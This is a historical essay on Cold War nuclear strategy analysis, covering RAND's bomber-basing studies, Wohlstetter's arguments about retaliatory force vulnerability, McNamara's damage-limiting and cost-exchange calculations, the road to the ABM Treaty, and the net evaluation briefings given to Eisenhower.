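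The entry point mattered because Soviet fighters were much less effective in the dark. The short routes from the United States came in from the north, where bombers could make little use of darkness in summer. Bombers that refuelled at southern bases could enter at night, and the Soviets would have to spread their fighters around the whole border.

Keeping a wing at an overseas operating base raised the wing's peacetime cost by more than half. The base's distance made little difference to the cost, except in the Arctic, where construction could cost five times as much.

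For the last distance, the team estimated how many Soviet bombers would get through and how much of what was on the ground they would wreck. One 40-kiloton bomb would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most bases. If the Soviets aimed 120 bombs at SAC's American bases, SAC would lose 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if crews had too little warning to fly away, and under 20 per cent if they had enough. Crews overseas could not count on enough warning, because five-sixths of their bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor.

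### Comparing the systems

The analysts compared how much each of four basing systems would cost if it had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets while under atomic attack.

| Wartime base | How the bombers reach their targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas, close to the Soviet Union | Short flights | Second cheapest if the Soviets aim 30 bombs at SAC; as expensive as air refuelling if they aim 120 |
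| Overseas, farther back | Longer flights with tankers | Worst overall |
| United States | Tankers | Safer, but very expensive |
| United States | Brief refuelling stops at overseas bases | Cheapest at both levels of attack |

Before counting any Soviet attacks on the bases, the RAND team estimated that a campaign with air refuelling would cost 3.2 times as much as one with ground refuelling. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, a RAND working paper, put the cost of one B-47 sortie against Leningrad at $2.3 million with ground refuelling and $8.6 million with air refuelling.

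The team also examined whether more radar, fighters, guns and blast protection could make the overseas operating bases viable. These measures raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but lowered the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent, which implies that they doubled the share of bombers that survived (1.3 / 2 = 0.65). But the Soviets could undo this gain by sending more bombs or bigger ones.

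This advice held up better under changed assumptions than anything from the game tables. When the number of Soviet bombs was quadrupled, the same option still came first, though the order of the others changed. The result depended more on the choice of target, because most of the calculated campaigns were against industry. Wohlstetter and colleagues conceded that overseas operating bases had an advantage in attacking an advancing army's supply lines, where targets changed quickly. Those bases would also look better if SAC could destroy the Soviet bomber force first, which the team thought unlikely.

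The RAND team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refuelling. A bomber would spend two or three hours on a base near the enemy, so the Soviets would usually find most of these bases empty. The team also recommended that SAC move its wings in the United States further inside the radar network and evacuate them automatically when the number of unidentified aircraft passed a set level. It suggested setting the level low enough to cause two or three false alarms a year, which would also serve as practice.

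### Briefings, resistance and adoption

In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work, according to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a follow-up study usually called R-290. RAND finished its first report in March 1953. Zarate and Sokolski describe widespread initial resistance in SAC, the rest of the Air Force and the Defense Department. The team responded with several months of briefings. Air Force headquarters set up a committee to examine the study, and the committee reported on 1 September.

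The standard account of the case is in a 1966 book on RAND by the political scientist Bruce L. R. Smith. He presented it as an example of outside experts changing military policy, and wrote that senior officers approved the main recommendations in the autumn of 1953. Many of the documents were still secret, so he had to rely heavily on people who had taken part.

Accounts from the participants' side disagree about when the Air Force accepted the study's main conclusion. Zarate, in his introduction to the Wohlstetter collection, says it had done so by late 1953. Henry Rowen, one of the study's four authors, writes in the same volume that the Air Force had accepted the conclusion and begun to carry it out by the end of 1955.

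R-266, dated April 1954, supports something in between. Wohlstetter and colleagues noted that since early that year Air Force plans had moved away from relying only on overseas operating bases, and that the Air Force now seemed to intend to fly "some" medium-bomber wings from the United States. They therefore called the old plan the "formerly programmed" system, which Zarate takes as a sign of their success. But they attributed the change to the growing Soviet stockpile, not to their own briefings. They may have been tactful because the Air Force was paying for the report.

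This is good evidence that the plan changed after headquarters had studied RAND's argument. It is weaker evidence about why.

### Other reasons to change the plan

In August 1953, between RAND's first report and the Air Force's decision, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. An officer who had never heard of Wohlstetter could have concluded from the test alone that crowded overseas airfields were a bad idea. The new Eisenhower administration was also cutting the Air Force's planned growth, which made a cheaper basing system attractive. SAC could also ask for any money saved on foreign airfields to be spent on aircraft.

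RAND was not alone in worrying about the bases either. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's review of its 264 reports on the subject, concludes that RAND sometimes identified threats to air bases well before its sponsors acknowledged them. But in 1956 RAND listed several other studies that bore on SAC's vulnerability, including one from the Air Force's Air Defense Command in February 1953, a month before RAND's first report.

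Longer-range bombers are a weaker explanation for the early change. The B-52 could reach the Soviet Union without overseas bases, but the Air Force expected to have only about one wing of them in 1956, so new aircraft cannot explain why it revised its plans for the B-47 in early 1954. Most likely, Soviet bombs made officers ready to consider an alternative, and RAND had already worked one out and estimated its cost. Without the study, the Air Force might have spent another year or two building the wrong kind of base.

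### What Strategic Air Command did

SAC changed more slowly than headquarters. In mid-1955 it still expected to depend on overseas bases for several years. Later in the decade it adopted Reflex Action, which kept a small number of bombers on alert at forward bases. This exposed fewer aircraft than the old plan did, but RAND had wanted bombers to use those bases only for refuelling. As B-52s and jet tankers arrived, SAC came to rely on flying from the United States and refuelling in the air, although R-266 had found ground refuelling better for heavy bombers as well as for the B-47. Air refuelling cost more, but it meant that SAC needed permission from fewer foreign governments.

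General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC until 1957, probably never accepted RAND's question, which was what would survive a Soviet first strike, because he expected to strike first. Fred Kaplan recounts that in 1957 LeMay told Robert Sprague, a businessman advising the government on nuclear defence, that if he saw the Soviets preparing an attack he would destroy their bombers on the ground, whatever national policy was.

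Kaplan's account depends on Sprague's memory of a conversation more than twenty years earlier, but RAND's reports make it more believable. In R-290, RAND argued that "pre-emptive" action could not make up for SAC's vulnerability, because a president would need time and wide consultation to decide on such an attack, and news of it might leak. RAND probably would not have included this argument unless some of its audience thought pre-emption could make up for the vulnerability.

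Some officers went on defending the overseas bases in public. In *Overseas Bases in Unlimited War*, General Smith (1959) accepted that missiles were making these bases more vulnerable but denied that this reduced their value. He pointed out that bases in Kansas were losing their protection too, as four hours' warning of bombers shrank to minutes' warning of missiles. Wohlstetter replied in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that he considered overseas bases "indispensable" and had written only about their role in supporting the nuclear deterrent.

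### Missiles and R-290

RAND had made General Smith's point about Kansas five years earlier. In February 1954, two months before R-266 came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that R-266's remedies would be "entirely ineffective" against long-range missiles. Evacuation needs warning, and improved radar would give at most three minutes. They calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers.

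RAND analysts proposed underground shelters because early missiles would be inaccurate. The chance that one missile destroys its target is 1 − 0.5^k, where *k* = (*R*/*C*)², *R* is the distance within which a warhead destroys the target, and *C* is the distance from the aim point within which half the missiles land.

A half-megaton warhead would destroy an unprotected bomber up to 17,400 feet away. If half the missiles landed within three nautical miles (about 18,200 feet) of their target, each would have roughly an even chance of destroying the bomber. A shelter costing about $567,000 reduced the distance at which a warhead would destroy the bomber to 3,600 feet, and the chance fell below 3 per cent. But if half the missiles landed within half a mile, the same shelter would fail about six times in ten. The same arithmetic caused alarm about American missile silos in the 1970s.

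R-290 extended the argument to the whole force in September 1956. By most accounts the Air Force had accepted the base study by then, yet RAND found that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent sizable American retaliation. Many SAC units had almost no warning, and the bombers took too long to leave their bases. RAND proposed some fifty measures costing about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Less than $60 million of that had to be committed at once.

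RAND also had to argue against rival models with more comforting results. In some government wargames, including some played at the highest levels, the Soviets devastated the United States and SAC still hit back. RAND objected that the organisers had usually assumed how much warning SAC would get, although a sensible enemy would try to reduce it. Officials who watched those games could reasonably have thought that they had already tested whether SAC could retaliate after a Soviet attack.

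SAC again followed some of the advice. It adopted the "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers sent up on a doubtful warning turn back unless they receive an order to go on. The Air Force later put its missiles in hardened underground silos, as R-290 had recommended. But it did not build blast shelters for the bombers. Instead, SAC kept about a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes, although RAND had warned that such schemes assumed too much warning and too quick a response.

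### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

In January 1959 Wohlstetter made the argument publicly in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He disputed the belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. He attributed this belief to Winston Churchill, Dean Acheson, George Kennan, Henry Kissinger and the leaders of both American parties, among others.

Wohlstetter replied that to retaliate, a force must operate safely in peacetime, survive the first strike, receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy protected targets. If 15 per cent of 1,000 bombers survive, half of those get their orders and reach Soviet airspace, and half of those get past the defences, fewer than 40 reach their targets. The attacker might be able to protect its people against so few.

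Wohlstetter did not think the Soviets wanted war. He thought a government in desperate trouble might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk, as Japan's leaders had in 1941. The British physicist Patrick Blackett, whom Zarate and Sokolski quote, answered in 1962 that Wohlstetter could never have "imagined himself in the position" of ordering such an attack. This is a strong objection to any claim that war was likely, because calculating what bombs can do to airfields doesn't show what Soviet leaders would dare to do, but it is a weaker objection to spending 5 per cent more on protection. Wohlstetter's team also based its assumptions about Soviet forces on American intelligence estimates, and often used lower figures. The Soviet long-range bomber force later proved much smaller than the intelligence agencies had predicted.

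Officials outside the Air Force already accepted the principle that a deterrent must survive attack, and the dispute was over whether American forces could still retaliate effectively after one. Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote in 1954 that the principle had been officially prominent since at least 1948. In R-290, RAND quoted the Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, insisting that American forces must be able to "react with devastating power" after a sudden atomic attack.

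Some people do seem to have changed their minds on that question. Rowen quotes the journalist Philip Taubman, who wrote that a RAND report of April 1953 "stunned" Trevor Gardner, a senior civilian in the Air Force. The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1958 about a new balance of power. A few months later Wohlstetter noted that Alsop's views "have altered", but he did not explain why. In November 1957 a government committee first led by Rowan Gaither, the chairman of RAND's board, told President Eisenhower that SAC was dangerously exposed. Eisenhower approved some measures to protect the bombers but did not share the committee's sense of emergency.

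The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik the month before, showing that it could build a long-range rocket. John F. Kennedy was already warning of a "missile gap" in 1958, before Wohlstetter's article appeared. In comments written around 1960 on Kennedy's speeches, Wohlstetter approved of his interest in forces that could strike back, but complained that the phrase "missile gap" reduced the problem to a comparison of numbers before an attack. A country with more missiles than its enemy could still lose nearly all of them in a first strike.

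By then the Eisenhower administration had stopped answering its critics with totals of missiles and bombers. It said instead that matching the Soviets was irrelevant and that there would be no "deterrence gap". Wohlstetter agreed with the reasoning but thought the conclusion was false. The administration had accepted his way of posing the question, or had at least found it useful in debate, but it had not accepted his answer.

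In 1961 Kennedy's new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller, and Rowen took a post there too. The belief that American forces were vulnerable became more common at the top of the government partly because people who already held it now worked there.

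## Did exchange calculations turn McNamara against defending cities?

RAND's bomber studies had estimated how much of the Air Force would survive a Soviet attack. In the 1960s Robert McNamara's Pentagon did the same for the American population. The Army wanted to put Nike-X, a system of radars and interceptor missiles, around the largest cities, for $8 billion to $24 billion depending on how many it covered. McNamara kept putting the decision off. The usual explanation is a study led by Glenn Kent, then an Air Force brigadier general, for the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown. Kent's team found that the Soviet Union could often counter American defences for less than they cost to build.

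The study gave McNamara a better argument, which he used for years. But he already thought that no defence could prevent tens of millions of deaths. Even after seeing the results, he kept damage limiting (reducing the harm of a nuclear attack through shelters, defences or the destruction of enemy weapons) as an official objective.

### Curves and budgets

The first version of the study, the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting*, came out on 21 January 1964. It modeled a Soviet attack on American cities in 1970 and calculated what share of the population and of manufacturing would survive for each amount spent on protection.

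Fallout shelters would save the most lives per dollar. If 400 Soviet missiles reached American cities and the country had no shelter programme, 30 per cent of the population would survive. Fallout shelters for everyone would cost $5.8 billion and raise that to 52 per cent. Adding blast shelters in the 22 largest metropolitan areas would cost another $10.4 billion and save a further 6 per cent of the population. Extending them to the 100 largest would cost $6.2 billion more and save another 2 per cent.

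Missile defence also gave diminishing returns. Each defended area needed a radar installation costing $400 million, plus interceptors at $1.25 million each. Kent's team measured a defence by the number of missiles the attacker had to send to be sure of destroying the target. A sensible attacker would hit undefended towns until he could do more damage per missile by attacking a defended city, so defending New York would partly move the attack somewhere else.

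The cheapest way to stop a Soviet missile was to destroy it before launch. The Soviets were then putting three missiles at each hardened site. A reliable American Minuteman missile cost $12 million and had a 60 per cent chance of destroying a site, so on average it would destroy 1.8 missiles, at less than $7 million each. This approach worked only if the Soviet missiles were still at the site when the Minuteman arrived, and it didn't work against missiles on submarines.

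To find the best split, the analysts looked for the point at which an extra dollar would save as much in any programme. Against 750 Soviet missiles, they allocated $5.8 billion to fallout shelters, $14.3 billion to missile defence for 25 areas, $0.6 billion to defending the same areas against bombers, and $7.4 billion to Minutemen aimed at missile sites. With this $28.1 billion package, 69 per cent of Americans would survive an attack on cities by the whole Soviet force, compared with about a quarter without it.

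### The cost-exchange ratio

So far the results favoured defence. The analysts then assumed that the Soviets added missiles, and calculated what the United States would have to spend on shelters and defences to restore the same level of survival. The cost-exchange ratio is one side's cost divided by the other's, or what one side must spend to cancel the effect of a dollar spent by the other. The study priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million.

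| Share of US industry surviving | US cost to offset one more Soviet missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3.2 to 1 |
| 60% | $140 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 70% | $260 million | 10.4 to 1 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 to 1 |

If the United States had built enough defences to save 60 per cent of its industry, and the Soviets responded with 100 more missiles at a cost of $2.5 billion, getting back to 60 per cent would cost the United States $14 billion. If the Soviets added more missiles again, the United States would have to spend more again to stay at 60 per cent. The cost ratio is worse for the defender at higher levels of survival because it has to protect smaller cities, each of which needs its own expensive radar.

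These ratios leave out the cheap option of destroying missiles before launch. When Kent's team included it, the United States could offset an extra dollar of Soviet missiles for only about 90 cents, which the richer country could afford. But this depended on the Soviets continuing to put three missiles at each site. If they put only one at each, saving 50 to 70 per cent of industry would cost the United States between $1.80 and $3 for every Soviet dollar. The Soviets could also send more missiles to sea, where American missiles could not target them. Raising the number of missiles that could not be targeted from 100 to 250 increased the cost of saving 60 per cent of industry from $11 billion to $27 billion.

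The January study estimated that defences could raise American survival from between 25 and 30 per cent to about 80 per cent, and it left the size of the budget to officials. It also noted "present indications of poor planning" by the Soviets, but their planning was already improving. By the end of 1964 the Pentagon expected the Soviets to deploy their next large missile one to a site, and a year later it reported that they were building single silos of at least two types.

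### The version McNamara gave the president

McNamara put the argument to President Johnson on 3 December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He assumed the country had already spent $20 billion on a balanced defence, enough for 54 per cent of the population to survive a Soviet first strike on cities. Another $10 billion would raise that to 62 per cent, or about 17 million more people. The Soviets could cancel the gain with about 250 improved missiles costing perhaps $6 billion. A further $10 billion would raise survival to 68 per cent, and the Soviets could cancel that for $5 billion. The United States would therefore spend about $1.70 for every Soviet dollar on the first increase and $2 on the second. For 80 per cent to survive, it would have to spend about four times as much as the Soviets.

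These figures help to check Kent's memoir, in which he describes briefing McNamara on a larger study finished in September 1964. The published report put the ratio of the defender's spending to the attacker's at 0.8 to 1 for saving 70 per cent of the population and 1.7 to 1 for saving 90 per cent. At 0.8 to 1 the defender spends less than the attacker, which gives little reason to abandon the defence of cities. Kent writes that his team realised the published figures were too low and showed McNamara revised ones of about 2 to 1 and 6 to 1. McNamara's figures of 2 to 1 at 68 per cent and 4 to 1 at 80 per cent fit the revised ones well.

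Kent's explanation for the revision is less convincing. He blames the official rouble-dollar exchange rate, but the Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), the report in question, says that the Pentagon had priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them. The 0.8 appears to be the ratio of total American spending ($28 billion) to total Soviet spending ($37 billion), whereas McNamara's memorandum compared the next increment on each side, which could account for much of the difference. Either way, the published report on its own could have supported a large defence programme.

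McNamara admitted that the Soviets might not respond. The next year, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he estimated what would happen if they did. A Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans under the existing programme. Spending $35.7 billion on damage limiting could reduce that to between 50 and 80 million. If the Soviets built more missiles and their own missile defence, a similar American effort would leave 75 to 100 million dead. The United States would also have to spend $11.7 billion more to be sure that its missiles could still destroy Soviet cities.

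### Where the number for assured destruction came from

McNamara called this last requirement assured destruction, and the United States had to be able to meet it even after a Soviet first strike. In the December 1964 memorandum he set the required damage at 25 per cent of the Soviet population and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviets, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that this much would.

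He also showed how the damage would increase with the number of one-megaton warheads that reached Soviet cities:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

Doubling the attack from 400 warheads to 800 would destroy only another 3 per cent of industry, because the extra warheads would fall on much smaller cities. This is a good reason not to buy the second 400, but it doesn't show whether losing 25 per cent of their people would deter Soviet leaders if losing 15 per cent would not. Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's systems analysis office, gave much the same account in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), written with K. Wayne Smith. They described the required level of destruction as a judgement about what would deter, influenced by the strongly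 diminishing returns.

The standard for industry soon fell from two-thirds to half because the Pentagon changed how it measured Soviet industry, a change unrelated to deterrence. In 1965 it adopted a broader measure, under which industry was less concentrated in a few cities, so the same attack destroyed a smaller share of it. That year's memorandum described destroying half of Soviet industry as unacceptable damage and based its cost estimate for assured destruction on the ability to deliver 400 one-megaton warheads. If two-thirds had been an estimate of what the Soviets could not bear, the Pentagon should have kept that standard and asked for more warheads.

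McNamara also used the number to refuse requests. In 1965 the services wanted $50.5 billion for strategic forces over five years, and he recommended $27.3 billion. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* presents assured destruction largely as a device for holding down such demands. According to the calculations in the December 1964 memorandum, the missiles already authorised could absorb a Soviet first strike and still kill 105 million people. This was well above the standard, so McNamara could tell the Air Force that it had enough.

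On 25 October 1963 Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy at the White House, sent Bundy a commentary on McNamara's latest memorandum, which the State Department later published. Kaysen compared three years of missile plans, which McNamara had justified in 1961 by the need to attack Soviet forces, in 1962 by the need to limit damage, and in 1963 by assured destruction. The planned number of missiles had gone from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972. Kaysen suspected that McNamara was asking for the fewest missiles the services would accept. He predicted that Enthoven would respond to his criticisms by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures".

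Kaysen also argued that the calculations were too pessimistic. McNamara wanted 1,200 Minutemen, partly because fewer might not be enough if six things went badly, such as American missiles proving unreliable and Soviet defences proving strong. Kaysen pointed out that even if each had a 50% chance of going badly, the chance of all six doing so together was 1 in 64. That December Kermit Gordon, the budget director, made a similar argument to Johnson in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. He used McNamara's own analysis to question whether the country needed more than 950 Minutemen, though it eventually built 1,000.

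McNamara had a reason to stop at several hundred warheads, since each additional one would add less destruction, and he set the percentages of destruction he required by guessing what would deter Soviet leaders. But he had settled on roughly how many missiles to build two years before he made assured destruction his main justification, so the warhead figure is better evidence of how he defended the size of the force than of how he chose it.

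### What McNamara thought before the study

In Kent's account of the study's effect, McNamara saw the ratios, called damage limiting a race that the United States would probably lose and should avoid, and proposed a treaty with the Soviet Union to restrict defences. Kent adds that limiting damage disappeared from the list of objectives in McNamara's 1964 memorandum to the president.

The second claim is wrong. The December 1964 memorandum names limiting damage as one of two strategic objectives and devotes many pages to it. McNamara still wanted fallout shelters for the whole population, although Congress had never passed the necessary law. He postponed the decision on building Nike-X by a year and asked for about $400 million to continue developing it. He delayed because he was unsure about the best design, how Nike-X would fit with other defences, the prospects for shelters, and how the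 Soviets would react. Only the last of these doubts came from the cost-exchange ratio. Another Pentagon paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, says that McNamara called his strategy "damage limiting" in 1964, the year Kent says he abandoned it.

McNamara's doubts also predate the study. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, an official guide to the documents of the Kennedy years, traces his views through his annual memoranda. In 1961, the year he was briefed on the existing war plan, he favoured hitting Soviet forces first and holding some weapons back. In 1962, even before his best-known speech in favour of this strategy, he wrote on a memorandum that a country's relative position after a nuclear war was not meaningful when "each side has the capacity to destroy the other's civilization". By August 1963 assured destruction had become his main justification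 for the missile force. Kaysen's commentary shows that McNamara also rejected a huge damage-limiting programme in the August memorandum, because even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion of defences could not keep American deaths below 30 million, and the Soviets would probably respond and raise the toll.

The January 1964 study cites a paper from Brown's office with almost the same title, dated 7 August 1963, three weeks before McNamara's memorandum. If McNamara saw that paper, Kent's work may have shaped the memorandum that seems to predate it. Kent's own account does not settle the timing, because he remembers the project starting early in 1964, which is hard to reconcile with a finished report of 29 graphs on 21 January.

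The idea of a treaty was not new either. On the day the January study came out, Johnson proposed to the disarmament conference in Geneva that both sides explore a verified freeze on strategic weapons, defensive as well as offensive. Officials must have prepared that proposal before Kent briefed McNamara on the September figures. McNamara may well have said what Kent remembers, but he would have been endorsing a position the United States had already taken.

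McNamara seems to have wanted more information in the months after the January study. According to the September report, the study led him to order further work, and in March 1964 his deputy asked the services how best to divide any given sum among the different kinds of defence. The question suggests that McNamara had not yet given up on defence, though it may have been meant to let the services discover for themselves how poor its prospects were.

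Other readers took different lessons from the same work. General Earle Wheeler told McNamara in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* that the recent studies had led him to "certain new conclusions". He wanted about $200 million to prepare for producing a missile defence, arguing that American offensive and defensive forces could not be in balance without one. Wheeler's written statement that the studies had helped change his views is more direct evidence of their influence than anything available for McNamara, although Wheeler also led a group of officers who mostly wanted the system.

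Kent says he also changed Enthoven's mind, on the narrower question of how many warheads to allow for attacking Soviet missile silos. Enthoven had allowed none, since the United States did not plan to strike first and the silos would probably be empty. Kent argued that one warhead per silo was worthwhile even if only a fifth of them still held missiles. His study's figures support this. A Minuteman cost $12 million and had a 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo, so with a fifth of the silos full, destroying each Soviet missile would cost $100 million on average. Offsetting the same missile with shelters and defences, while saving 60 per cent of industry, would cost $140 million. According to Kent, Enthoven and Brown agreed, and the planning figure rose from zero to one warhead per silo, so in this case the study led officials to plan for more damage limiting.

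Kent writes that Enthoven drafted the strategic sections of McNamara's memoranda and that McNamara reviewed them line by line. The memoranda are therefore good evidence of what McNamara was willing to sign, but weaker evidence of which arguments had persuaded him. The most likely effect of Kent's work was to change McNamara's reason for opposing a large defence. In 1963 he said mainly that the defence could not save enough people, an objection that a better interceptor might have answered. From 1964 he could also say that the Soviets could cancel any lives it saved for less money than the United States would spend to save them.

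### Glassboro and the Sentinel decision

Despite this argument, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs still disagreed about missile defence when they met Johnson in Texas on 6 December 1966. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) lists it first among five major disagreements. Johnson put money for a system in his next budget but held off deploying it while he tried to arrange talks with the Soviets, who were building a missile defence around Moscow.

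In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and had McNamara explain why defences would lead both sides to build more missiles. Kosygin was not persuaded, and McNamara recalled years later that the premier grew angry and said defence was moral and offence immoral. McNamara may have embellished the story, but Kosygin had said something similar in public in February 1967, when he told reporters in London that a missile defence might cost more than offensive missiles but that its purpose was to save lives.

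Kosygin was therefore willing to accept that McNamara might be right about the cost, but he rejected the inference that because defence costs more, a country should not defend itself. That inference depends on a belief that the other side will always respond and a willingness to leave one's own cities exposed, and Kent's curves could not provide either.

On 18 September McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence after all. He spent most of the speech explaining why a defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, then said the country would deploy a light system, soon named Sentinel, against China. It would cost about $5 billion.

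Sentinel did not contradict the exchange model, because China had no intercontinental missiles and could not afford to add hundreds of them in reply. In a 1965 memorandum, McNamara had written that a defence against such a country looked technically feasible, and had kept open the option of a light system for $5 billion to $8 billion. But he expected no significant Chinese threat to the continental United States before 1975 at the earliest, so the model cannot explain the hurry, though politics can. The Joint Chiefs and powerful senators wanted a system, the Soviets were building one, and Johnson faced an election the next year in which Republicans could accuse him of leaving the country undefended. McNamara was overruled, although he had not changed his argument, and the Joint Chiefs regarded Sentinel as the first stage of the larger defence he opposed.

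### How the Soviets came to sign the ABM Treaty

Less than five years after Glassboro, the Soviet Union agreed to almost exactly what Kosygin had rejected. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 prohibited a nationwide missile defence and limited each country to two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site.

The best-known account that credits this change to ideas is the political scientist Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation*. Adler argued that American strategists and scientists had formed an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how the world works and what policy should aim for. In his account, they persuaded their own government that defences could make nuclear war more likely and would feed an arms race. The idea then spread to Soviet experts through private conferences and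 later through the arms talks, until the two governments shared enough understanding to make a treaty.

In January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence at a conference in India organised by Pugwash, an international association of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Their Soviet colleagues objected much as Kosygin later did. Discussions continued through Pugwash and a smaller Soviet-American study group, and by the end of the 1960s several prominent Soviet scientists agreed with the Americans.

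But Soviet experts could make this calculation without American help. In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership urging it to accept the American proposal for a mutual halt to missile defences. He recalled in his memoirs that he and other weapons designers had worked out for themselves that an opponent with similar resources could overcome a defence more cheaply than the defender could build it. The leadership ignored his advice at the time, which suggests that an expert's belief in the argument was not enough to change policy.

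By 1969 the Soviet leadership had better reasons to listen to arguments for limiting missile defence. The Moscow system was difficult and expensive to build, and it could do little against a large attack with decoys. The United States was also developing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, which would make attacking even cheaper. American defensive technology was generally ahead, and in March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with a new programme, Safeguard. The Soviet leadership could therefore have wanted to stop the competition in missile defence because it expected to lose, even if it didn't accept any theory of stability.

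The balance of offensive forces had changed too. In mid-1965 the United States had 854 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 224. A 1966 analysis published in the National Security Archive's *Presidential Memorandum on Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* reported that the Soviet force was growing faster than expected and would become a secure second-strike deterrent. By the time arms talks opened in November 1969, the two sides had roughly equal numbers. Giving up defences was therefore much less risky for the Soviet negotiators than it would have been in 1967, when Kosygin was asked to do so while his country was still behind in missiles.

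Cost and parity explain the timing better than Adler's account does, because American scientists had been making their case to Soviet colleagues since at least 1964. His account helps to explain the form of the agreement. If the two governments had only wanted to save money, each could have quietly cut its own programme. Instead they signed a treaty and wrote in its preamble that limiting missile defences would help to curb the offensive arms race, as McNamara had argued at Glassboro. But Soviet leaders were still unwilling to leave their country exposed. After signing, they kept the missile defence around Moscow and continued to spend heavily on air and civil defence.

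## What did leaders take from briefings on the results of nuclear war?

McNamara worked through exchange calculations in detail. Presidents rarely did, but in most years from the mid-1950s to 1963 a group of officers told the president how many people a nuclear war would kill. Eisenhower and Kennedy seem to have found these briefings disturbing. It is harder to show that they learned anything new from them, and the war plans changed slowly, if at all.

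### The net evaluations

The officers worked for the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret staff under the National Security Council, where presidents discuss foreign and military policy with their senior advisers. The Eisenhower administration set up the subcommittee in 1955 to estimate the damage from a Soviet attack, and the next year told it to examine the American attack in detail too. The full reports are mostly still secret, but summaries appear in the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

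| Report | War assumed | Estimated deaths | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Soviet attack in 1960 | 85 million Americans, or 46 million with air defences on alert | Both countries devastated |
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million Americans; 196 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies | United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962 on alerted American forces | 60 million Americans; 96 million Soviets | United States, in damage suffered |
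| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48 to 71 million Americans; 67 million Soviets; 76 million Chinese | Partly censored |
| 1962 | Either side strikes first in 1965 | Millions on both sides | United States |
| 1963 | Either side strikes first, 1964 to 1968 | "High casualties" on both sides | Neither |

The results depended heavily on how the staff assumed the war would begin. In the 1957 report, the war began with smuggled atomic bombs exploding in New York and Washington. The explosions warned Strategic Air Command, and its bombers took off in time to destroy the Soviet Union's remaining ability to attack. A year earlier, RAND had complained that official wargames assumed the bombers would get a convenient amount of warning. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee (1958) played a single Soviet plan against a single American one, so Eisenhower could not tell how much the result would change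 if either side planned differently.

### Eisenhower's "human limit"

The clearest case in these years of an official learning something from a briefing is Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. In the mid-1950s he disputed a statement that megaton weapons would cause tremendous loss of life in the Soviet Union. His adviser on atomic energy, Gerard Smith, could not correct him then because others in the room lacked the necessary security clearance. Smith later told him privately that a successful American attack would cause tens of millions of Russian casualties, not counting those from fire damage. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes the State Department record of the episode, which is unusual in showing what an official thought before he was corrected.

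Eisenhower probably had less to learn. In a diary entry of 23 January, Eisenhower (1956) described an estimate in which the American economy collapsed almost completely. Two weeks later he told the National Security Council that he saw no clear alternative to "the drift toward war" and asked his advisers for ideas. That August he called the problem "virtually unsolvable". *The Ironies of Apocalypse Management*, which quotes both remarks, does not connect them to the evaluations, but the dates make a link plausible. It also describes him as keeping his policies while admitting that he had no answer.

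The 1958 briefing had a more definite result. Eisenhower had told the staff to assume an American attack on both military targets and cities, and they included every city of more than 25,000 people and aimed 100 megatons at Moscow. Smith raised questions about morality and excessive destruction. Eisenhower thought the level of destruction was about right, since the attack would "paralyze the Russian nation", but he thought going further would be wrong. He said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. The council's minutes recorded his remarks at the time, so they are good evidence of his view.

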